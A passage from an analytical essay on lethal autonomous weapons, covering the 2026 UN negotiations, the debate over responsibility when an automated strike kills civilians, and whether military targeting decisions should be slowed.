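The text still included predictability that afternoon. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, Peru's delegate said the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability were worth preserving, and Chile's delegate regretted only that explainability no longer had equal standing with them. Many delegations said they were ready to accept the package as it was. Norway's delegation called it a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that further weakening would make it hard to reach agreement. Belgium had given a similar warning at the March session, when it spoke of a "consensus spree" of deleted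 paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF).

The text was weakened further before the Group adopted its set of elements by consensus on the night of 4 September. The adopted version reportedly omits predictability, reliability, the December draft's ethical considerations and any human review of targets. In den Bosch's summary the following week, recorded in a United Nations transcript, is consistent with this. He described a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but did not mention predictability or ethics. At the same meeting, Austria regretted the deletion of important paragraphs and the "partly fundamental" changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute.

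Austria did not name them. In the open sessions, Russia and the United States objected most strongly to the predictability paragraph as it stood, and Turkey and the Emirates wanted it softened. The sessions do not show who insisted on removing it, because delegates did much of the final bargaining in informal meetings. It is even less clear who wanted the reference to ethics removed. That reference asked only for "due regard", but it gave some recognition to the Holy See's argument that lawful killing may still be wrong.

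"Understanding" a weapon is a lower standard than finding it reliable. An army may understand that its drone misidentifies one lorry in ten. The rule against weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit seems to have survived, although the United States called it unclear and duplicative. Such a drone might still break that rule, but a lawyer would have to argue that it does, whereas the July draft would have settled the question.

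By the Chair's account, the text still affirms that IHL applies, contains prohibitions, and requires human judgement and control so that the use of these weapons complies with the law. It also specifies how people exercise that control, and includes measures on reducing risks throughout a weapon's life and on responsibility and accountability. Unlike the Group's 2019 principles, the set of elements at least begins to set a minimum for what a person must know or do. Russia and the United States joined the consensus on it.

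The adopted text also defines autonomous weapons. On 4 September, before the adoption, the Chair put the Group's understanding of the definition on record in a session the United Nations transcribed. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, and the Group had turned down proposals to define these weapons by purpose or primary function. On that reading, a Patriot battery in manual mode would still count as an autonomous weapon, because its crew can switch it to auto-fire.

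The Chair also distinguished between groups and categories of target. The definition appears to exclude a weapon sent against a particular formation that the people planning the attack have picked out. It includes a weapon that is given a class of targets and determines which objects to attack. The American directive makes a similar distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The definition therefore covers the drone around the town and any other weapon that looks for "launchers" in general, but not software that proposes targets for a person to approve, however quickly the person approves them.

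### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The set of elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. SIPRI (2025) had called the end of 2026 a critical juncture, when the Group's mandate would expire and states would have to extend, adapt or replace the forum. Austria and others wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on another verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives that verb as "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate", which is probably the same word before it was translated into French and back.

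Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She recalled that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

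How much was lost by using "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" is debatable. The previous mandate covered elements of an instrument, and the new one covers the instrument itself, so governments will have to write complete provisions and choose between "must" and "should" in each. Given the consensus rule, a mandate to negotiate would not have guaranteed a treaty either. But it would have committed Russia and the United States to the idea that the talks were meant to end in an agreement between states, and "elaborate" lets them attend without conceding that.

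SIPRI had also warned that states might miss the chance to connect these talks with wider discussions of military AI. So far they have not made that connection, and the new mandate again concerns lethal autonomous weapons. The experts can reopen what was dropped from the text in September, including predictability and the number of engagements, and Norway has already said that the text needs debugging. They also have to recommend whether the result of their work should be binding. If they keep to consensus, a state that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also block that recommendation in 2028.

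## Who is responsible when an automated strike is unlawful

Governments have agreed since 2019 that responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a UN draft that repeated this in March 2026. The principle does not identify which person is responsible. Some philosophers think that if a weapon is autonomous enough, there may be no such person. Lawyers also worry that several people may each have done something wrong, but too little for a court to convict any of them.

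### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which discusses civilian machines, argues that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible as long as it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Machines that learn during use undermine this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Nobody operated the lift wrongly, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do after changing its own settings. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible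 for what it does.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not misidentified them. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow's argument has four premises:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
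2. The programmers are not responsible, because they warned the buyers of the risk or because the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

Using such a weapon is therefore unethical. Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and nobody answers for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible makes a war unjust, though isolated accidents do not.

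Sparrow argues that a responsibility gap arises only when a machine acts on something like its own reasons. Using a weapon that is merely unpredictable is like firing artillery, where the officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible for the result. A drone that mistakes one vehicle for another is probably still comparable to artillery.

### Which premises the critics deny

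According to Sparrow, armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for whatever a weapon does, which amounts to denying the third premise. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also rejects the responsibility gap, arguing that our existing moral understanding of war lets us assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise treats AI as the latest in a series of technologies, from artillery to long-range missiles, that have moved soldiers further from the people they kill without changing the moral rules.

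The commander did control the decision to take the risk, so it is reasonable to expect the commander to explain every strike. But blaming the commander for every wrongful strike, however careful the preparation, would sometimes mean punishing them for something they could not control. Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.

Sparrow likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that nobody controls them but too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that when children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, kill people, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the other adults who armed them are undoubtedly responsible. Anyone who gives a weapon to a child, or to a machine that is not competent to use it, is at least negligent.

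Simpson and Müller accept that a different gap exists, and they think it is tolerable. Engineers build a bridge to withstand the floods they can reasonably expect. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". For a weapon, this might permit one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants. If regulators, engineers and officers have all done their jobs, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death, and using the weapon can still be just. This contradicts Sparrow's first premise, at least if being responsible means being open to blame.

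Such a weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The first condition concerns each civilian's risk of death, not the error rate per attack. An army would presumably fail it if a more accurate weapon led it to attack so often that it made more mistakes in total.

Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a dam that could burst but still makes a flood-prone valley safer. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the army creates the risk to civilians that it takes credit for lowering, whereas nobody chooses a flood. If safer weapons made a government more willing to go to war, civilians might have been better off without them.

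The essay in The Gradient challenges the premise about punishment. But even if a machine could respond to blame, punishing it would mean little to the victims' relatives unless they believed it really suffered.

Kevin Jon Heller, the law professor who expects machines to obey IHL better than soldiers do, accepts that nobody will be criminally responsible for some deaths. But the same is true of wars between humans. Bo (2025) reports in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that Heller's examples include a soldier who genuinely mistakes a vehicle for a tank and attacks it. In Heller's view, the gap matters only if machines make it larger. A real case supports the comparison. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but said there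 had been no war crime, because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable either, and that armies may use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole organisation.

### An ambulance on a supply road

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to patrol a supply road for two hours one night and destroy any military trucks it finds. A captain chooses the road, the time and the target profile. An operator launches the drone, watches its video and can abort a strike. A colonel commands both of them, and a private company developed the software. The drone misidentifies an ambulance as a military truck, although a red cross is visible on the ambulance's side, and destroys it, killing the driver and three patients.

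International humanitarian law (IHL) protects ambulances, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or against medical vehicles that display an emblem of the Geneva Conventions. Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the general mental requirement. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

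An operator destroys an ambulance, having mistaken it for a military truck. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent, so even a careless mistake can be enough. Without evidence that the operator knew the vehicle was an ambulance, prosecutors have no case at the ICC.

Suppose the operator sees the red cross with ten seconds left and does nothing. This seems as bad as deliberately firing on the ambulance, but it may be harder to prosecute. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the law seems to treat failing to act as equivalent to acting only when a crime is defined by its result, such as causing death. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks by their result, but the Rome Statute defines them by conduct, such as "directing"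 an attack, and the operator did not direct an attack in those ten seconds. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, Bo has examined the same problem through the example of a weapon that is set to attack a tank but instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Bo expects people's failures to supervise machines to become the main cause of unlawful attacks, so the problem is likely to matter more in future.

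The captain's guilt depends on what the captain knew. If tests had shown that the drone almost never confuses ambulances with trucks, sending it was probably reasonable. But suppose a test report gave a 10% chance of misidentifying an ambulance at night, and the captain knew that a field hospital used the road. A captain who sent the drone anyway, without wanting to hit an ambulance, consciously took that risk, which lawyers call recklessness. Some legal systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for people who foresee a possible harm and accept it. A captain who had read the report would know about the danger without understanding the software, which counts against GIGA's argument that nobody involved with an autonomous weapon understands or controls enough of it to be culpable.

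Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 as excluding recklessness, and Bo cites a 2008 decision in the Katanga case to support the view that crimes of this kind require direct intent. The captain might therefore be convicted under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard but acquitted at the ICC.

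Repeated missions make the captain's state of mind harder to classify. If 20 ambulances use the road while the drone is searching, and it has an independent 10% chance of misreading each one, the chance that it misreads at least one is 88%. Over three such missions, the chance rises to 99.8%. A prosecutor could argue that the captain knew an ambulance would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence could answer that the charge concerns one particular ambulance, for which the risk was only 10%. Article 30 does not specify which of these risks to consider.

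Bo expects courts to rely more on whether the accused understood and could foresee the risk. Yet the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* reports that an earlier article by Bo found that even a standard such as *dolus eventualis* would often be too high to convict people who work with these machines, because the machines change how users perceive a situation. An officer who has seen hundreds of correct identifications may not consider that the next one could be wrong. Courts could go further and punish negligence, where the accused did not notice the risk but should have. That would probably cover too many people, since soldiers often make careless mistakes in war and prosecutors could charge only a few of them.

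The colonel may be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It is much easier to prove that the colonel should have known something than that the colonel intended it. But the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and perhaps neither the captain nor the operator did.

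Treating the drone as the subordinate does not solve this problem. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, adds that the doctrine depends on a relationship between people, which differs from a person's control over a weapon. The colonel is therefore liable only if the captain's recklessness counts as a crime.

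The developers would be guilty if they had deliberately trained the software to attack ambulances. Otherwise, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent or to show that the developers caused the strike, since other people made several decisions between their work and the attack. A civil claim is more promising because, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC notes, it does not require the same state of mind as a crime. If the company hid the 10% error rate, the relatives would have a strong argument. If it told the army, Sparrow would say responsibility passed to those who used the weapon anyway. The relatives might still lose for other reasons. American law, for example, shields many military contractors that followed government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of.

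The state is the easiest party to identify. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation for violations where appropriate. The relatives would have to prove a violation, but not that anyone intended to hit an ambulance. Using the drone on a road with ambulances, despite its reported 10% error rate, would very probably violate the duty to take precautions. If the reported rate had been 0.1%, the state might argue that it had made a reasonable mistake and so had broken no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether that is a good defence. Even relatives with a strong claim may have nowhere to bring it, because the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

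### When an officer approved the strike

Now suppose the drone cannot fire until an officer approves the target. The software labels the vehicle "military truck", and the officer approves the strike. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who thinks it unclear whether an unlawful attack caused by an autonomous system's failure counts as the user's act. The approval settles that doubt here, because the officer clearly directed an attack at this vehicle.

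The officer may still be no easier to convict, having honestly believed the vehicle was a truck and being able to point to the label as evidence. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 with the example of fighter pilots whose computers mark other aircraft as friend or foe. It is unclear whether a pilot who relies on a wrong mark is responsible for the result.

The officer's responsibility depends largely on what else they could see and how long they had. An officer who had clear video and several minutes but did not look at it was negligent. Negligence is not enough for a conviction at the ICC, although it may be an offence under national military law. If the officer noticed something like a red cross and approved the strike anyway, the case is closer to recklessness. An officer with 45 seconds and no video could hardly have discovered the mistake, and most of the fault lies with whoever set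 that pace.

Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a strike can already avoid feeling responsible. The person who estimates casualties may feel that the commander pressed for an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the estimate was sound. When they use software, each of them can blame that too.

### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame someone who had little power to prevent the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

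Much of the evidence comes from aviation. Elish, quoted by Bo, reports that automated systems took over more control of flights, but responsibility "remained focused on the figure of the pilot". In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after its pilots mishandled a stall. The stall warning had stopped when the aircraft's readings fell outside the range the system accepted. It sounded again when a pilot began to respond correctly, which suggested that the correct response was a mistake.

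Bo sees the same tendency in some accidents with self-driving cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver deserved some blame. People in a moral crumple zone have often done something wrong, which makes it easier to overlook everyone else's part in the failure.

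In the ambulance case, the ICC's demanding standard of intent would probably protect the officer from a war crime conviction, but the army could still demote or dismiss the officer for a lesser fault. It could then announce that it had dealt with the problem and use the same software the next night. To judge whether the punishment was fair, an investigator would have to ask whether the officer had enough information, time and power to prevent the strike. Supporters of meaningful human control ask almost the same question before an attack, so it would be hard to justify blaming an officer who lacked such control.

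### What courts and inquiries have decided

Bo reported in May 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers therefore have to use decisions about human attackers and accidents with civilian machines to predict how a court would treat the ambulance case.

Inquiries have examined older automated systems. In March 2003 an American Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the battery shot it down near the border between Kuwait and Iraq, killing both of the jet's crew. A British board of inquiry listed contributing factors including the system's criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the battery crew's training and a likely fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. The board investigated the causes of the accident and did not decide whether anyone had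 committed a crime.

In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled on the merits. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault.

### Records, signatures, investigations and compensation

To tell a careful captain from a reckless one, investigators need to know what information the captain had. Besides the drone's flight, a useful record would therefore include the software version, the sensor data, what appeared on the operator's screen and for how long, and which test results the captain had received. As Matthias explains, engineers cannot simply read what a neural network has learned, but they can test how it behaves. If the army kept the images and the software, they could rerun the software on those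 images, vary the angle or the light, and measure how often it fails. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, has published a call for mandatory disclosure of algorithms for reviews after strikes. Armies have a good reason to resist full publication, since an enemy could use the details to disguise its trucks, but they could still show the details to investigators with security clearance.

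Pope Leo's encyclical calls for an identifiable chain of responsibility, and an army could provide one by requiring named people to sign for particular decisions. Their signatures would mean little unless they could have refused to sign. If only the officer who approves the strike has to sign, the army will have created a moral crumple zone in advance. Whoever accepted the 10% error rate should also sign for it, and whoever decided how many targets an officer must review in an hour should sign for the pace.

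States already have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but investigators who are looking for a criminal may stop once they find an honest mistake. The article in Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations with guaranteed access, modelled on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Under those rules, investigators try to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame. Such an investigation would probably do more than a trial to protect the next ambulance, because people speak more freely when they are not defending themselves. The victims' relatives might reasonably want both, and an army would then have to keep the safety investigation separate from any prosecution.

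*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes an international remedy for civilians harmed in war. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof points out that nobody is currently liable for harm that is lawful and unintended. If states were liable without fault, the relatives would only have to prove that the army's drone destroyed the ambulance. They would not need the test report or evidence of what the captain was thinking.

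Liability of this kind would also give governments a reason to care about the total number of mistakes, which IHL does not limit. If a state paid the same amount for each wrongful attack, its total bill would rise with the number of wrongful attacks, even if its error rate per attack had fallen. Simpson and Müller's account of blame is compatible with such payments. They argue that a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even if the company was right to sell the drug.

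A rich state might treat compensation as a cost of fighting. Governments that reject binding rules on autonomous weapons are also unlikely to accept automatic liability for them. The Vincennes settlement suggests that a government may be more willing to pay if it does not have to admit fault. But a state could compensate victims' relatives without telling them who sent the drone or why, and Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know both.

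## Whether targeting decisions should be slowed

If officers have too little time to notice mistakes, slowing their decisions could help, but delay can also kill people. Whether an army should slow down depends on what it would lose by waiting, which varies greatly from one target to another.

### The military case for speed

Missile defence leaves the least time. Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a warship. It will hit in 67 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each interception in turn, the officer has less than seven seconds for each. Nobody can check much in seven seconds, so navies let guns such as Phalanx fire by themselves.

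Targets on land usually leave more time, but many move. ABC News' *Ukraine's 24/7 battlefield drone operation wins tech race* quotes a man explaining why a Ukrainian drone regiment hurries: "while those cars, vehicles and tanks are still there, we can hit them". American joint doctrine has a separate procedure, "dynamic targeting", for targets that staff find too late to include in a plan. It gives priority to "time-sensitive" targets, which need an immediate response because they are fleeting or will soon endanger friendly forces.

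Military theorists also value fast decisions in general. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle sooner changes the situation before its opponent has responded, so the opponent keeps acting on outdated information. The US Marine Corps adopted this idea in its manual *Warfighting* (1997), which holds that whoever decides consistently faster gains a great and often decisive advantage. An army that decides faster might win sooner and lose fewer soldiers. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicts that by 2027 people will be partly or fully removed from decisions about engaging targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* adds that the first side to master autonomous warfare may gain an advantage that decides the war.

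Boyd's theory puts most weight on orientation, or how well a side understands its situation, so it favours haste less than it seems to. A fast decision based on a wrong picture gains nothing. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, quotes a similar view, that the advantage will go to the system that "possesses more data and better understands that data". If both armies speed up equally, neither gets ahead, but officers on both sides have less time to check.

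### Jamming and the last stage of flight

Ukrainian soldiers give a different reason for wanting autonomy: the enemy cuts their radio links. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, an officer with the call sign "Secret" compares a drone's signal to a song playing from a speaker. A jammer can drown it out with a louder speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so the listener can't follow the words. Some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to where they last had a good signal. Secret's unit switches its jammer on and off to keep the ones that turn back circling until they run out of fuel.

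Jamming has made drones much less effective. In a 2024 Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, now hit only 30% to 50% of their targets. For new pilots, the rate could be as low as 10%. The official named jamming as the main problem.

Manufacturers responded with "target lock". According to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the link fails. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the onboard computer on one Ukrainian model takes over for the last 500 metres.

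Soldiers who use these systems are enthusiastic about them. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands Ukraine's 58th brigade, says in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* that the technology helps his troops overcome jamming and strike "in challenging conditions". In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot in the brigade, call sign "Mex", says of a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses operations for another regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact.

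Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the guidance modules, says that one brigade raised its hit rate from 20% to 80% with them. The results are preliminary, and Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in them. But if the figures are right, the brigade needs an average of 1.25 drones per hit instead of five, which matters a great deal to an army that Russian forces outnumber about three to one.

These arguments mostly support getting through jamming, not deciding faster. A pilot who has target lock can watch a vehicle for ten minutes before selecting it, as long as the link holds and the vehicle stays. Ukraine could therefore take longer to choose many of its targets and still keep the autonomy its soldiers want.

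Target lock removes the chance to change one's mind. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if a bus pulls up beside the target in that time, a pilot without a link cannot stop the strike. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell either. But The Kyiv Independent also describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which found the car on its own. Developers could use this method to extend target lock to 100 kilometres or more. At the same speed, the drone would fly for at least an hour, long enough for soldiers to leave a vehicle and civilians to get in.

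### Speed as a motive

Pope Leo's second criterion in paragraph 199 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* is that speed and efficiency must not be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions.

The word "supreme" leaves room for some fast decisions. A captain who switches on Phalanx acts quickly to save the crew. An officer who approves names quickly because headquarters wants a higher daily total has let speed become the purpose. One can tell these cases apart by asking what the military would lose if the decision took an hour longer. It would lose the captain's ship, but a delay by the officer may only mean that fewer names get through the system.

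Commanders could object that more strikes today will shorten the war and so save lives. This is sometimes true, and Leo's criterion does not specify how sure commanders must be. Other people would also find it hard to establish a commander's real motive.

According to RIIAL, the Holy See's November 2026 paper repeated this criterion. The paper also treats supervision as nominal if the pace leaves no real chance to refuse. This test is easier to apply than the criterion because an army's logs can show an outsider how many recommendations an officer received in an hour and how long each stayed on the screen.

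### Time to verify and time to cancel

International humanitarian law sets no minimum time for a targeting decision. It requires attackers to verify targets only as far as is feasible, which states generally take to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A captain with 67 seconds to decide therefore has to make only the checks that are practicable in that time.

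Who caused the shortage of time seems to matter. The captain was short of time because the enemy had fired a missile. But if a headquarters tells ten officers to approve 1,000 targets an hour, it can hardly argue afterwards that a closer look was not feasible, since it could have assigned more officers or approved fewer targets. The treaties do not draw this distinction explicitly, but it follows fairly naturally, because the duty covers people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them.

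Operators can carry out the duty to cancel a strike only if they have a working link to the weapon. Ukrainian investigators say that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio antenna chose its own final target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, which cites *The New York Times*. The investigators work for one side in the war, and wreckage is better evidence that a drone had no antenna than that it chose the target itself. If they are right on both points, nobody could have cancelled the attack after launch.

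Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has said that "humanity is losing control" of such weapons, though he called this a subjective opinion. His worry deserves more attention than the same worry from someone who already wanted to ban drones, because he depends on them as much as any commander does.

### Automated forces that react to each other

In "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability" (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer describe a danger that careful review of individual targets would not remove. They imagine two hostile countries whose swarms of autonomous weapons patrol close to each other during a crisis. Each swarm has to react within seconds, because the slower one may lose most of its weapons. Each country can test its own software, but not how it will interact with the enemy's. One swarm might then mistake a sudden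 movement, a malfunction or a glint of sunlight for an attack and fire. The other would fire back, and the two countries might be at war before anyone in either government had made a decision.

Altmann and Sauer point to financial markets, where trading programs have already interacted in ways nobody intended. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to the official investigation, automated traders had been rapidly selling the same contracts back and forth. The fall stopped after an exchange in Chicago paused trading in one of these contracts for five seconds.

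That pause shows that even a very short delay can stop this kind of spiral. But the exchange could stop every trader at once, and no institution can stop two armies that way. A country that builds a five-second pause into its own swarm gives the enemy a five-second advantage. Governments would probably need an agreement, perhaps to keep the swarms some distance apart, so that neither side could gain much by firing first.

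Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the Holy See's November paper gives the same warning. The Vatican's foreign minister had earlier told the UN Security Council that AI in missile defence and space systems creates a risk of miscalculation, and that AI in nuclear command brings "new unknown risks", according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. These warnings are still forecasts, because no war is known to have begun this way. They also apply much more to rivals at peace than to Ukraine and Russia, who are already fighting.

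### What happened in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the early-warning centre near Moscow, had to tell the leadership whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar later detected nothing. Investigators concluded that sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

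Delay clearly helped in Petrov's case. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so he had some minutes to think, and his superiors could wait for the radar. A system that launched missiles as soon as the satellites reported an attack would have started a nuclear war.

Petrov's case proves that a person with a few minutes can catch a machine's error, but not how often that happens. People remember him because he was right, and nobody has counted the times a doubtful officer held back and people died as a result. Extra minutes do not always help either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner despite having correct data. Petrov also may not have prevented a war, since he did not control any missiles and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

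The 1983 case was also unusual because a mistaken launch was so much more dangerous than a short delay. A launch would have killed millions of people, while the Soviet Union could have waited a few minutes and still retaliated from its submarines. A platoon under mortar fire, by contrast, risks more casualties with each minute it waits for a strike on the mortar.

### How much time each target gets

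Suppose an army keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock to approve or refuse the targets that software proposes. Together they have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they can spend 14.4 minutes on each, enough to watch the video, read the no-strike list and call someone who knows the area.

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets an hour, the rate that American army leaders hope to reach one day. The ten reviewers have 600 minutes an hour between them, or 36 seconds for each target. To get back to 14.4 minutes for each, the army would need 240 reviewers on duty at once.

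Both figures assume, unrealistically for a battle, that targets arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If half of a day's 1,000 targets arrive within two hours, the ten reviewers have only 2.4 minutes for each of those 500, even though the daily average is still 14.4 minutes. To know whether its officers have enough time, an army would therefore have to look at its busiest hours, and the pace of strikes in Gaza and Iran suggests that those can be very busy.

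Keeping 240 reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take at least 720 people. The American targeting cell of 2003 was larger, with more than 2,000 staff. A rich army could spend part of what software saves on people to check its proposals. This would be much harder for Ukraine, which wants automation largely because it is short of soldiers.

### Which decisions can wait

An ammunition depot, a bridge or a headquarters building will usually still be there tomorrow, so a planned strike on one can nearly always wait 15 minutes and often a day. Missile defence leaves no time for delay once a missile is incoming, so people have to deliberate beforehand, when they check the airspace, choose the target profile and decide whether to switch the system on.

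Many of the decisions that leave the least time are also among the easier ones to get right. A missile or an attack drone has nobody aboard, has no civilian use and moves in a recognisable way, though a crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacker can still kill hundreds of people. It is far harder to judge whether a man in a house is a fighter, or whether it is acceptable to kill the four people next door in an attack on him, but most such targets stay in one place long enough for someone to consider the decision.

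The Kyiv Independent reports that there is no chance of Ukraine's deep-strike drones choosing their own targets soon, even though they fly far beyond radio range, because they spend too much time over Russian cities. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* similarly warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. People can choose an oil refinery as a target days in advance, so Ukraine loses little by leaving that decision to them.

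Slowing decisions is difficult with mobile targets, because a rocket launcher that has just fired may drive away within minutes. If the commander waits ten minutes, the family in the house beside it may survive, or the launcher may escape and fire on a city that evening. No general rule can determine which is more likely. An army could make a slower procedure its default and let a named commander skip it after recording why delay would lead to deaths. Commanders under pressure would be tempted to call every target urgent, so someone outside the unit would have to count how often they claimed urgency.

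### Ways to slow planned strikes

The simplest method is a minimum review time. The software could block approval until, say, ten minutes after the reviewer opens the file, but allow rejection immediately. If each reviewer handles one file at a time, ten reviewers could approve at most 60 targets an hour. The army would lose some targets that moved during those ten minutes. A bored reviewer might also open the file, ignore it for ten minutes and then approve the target, in which case the delay would achieve nothing.

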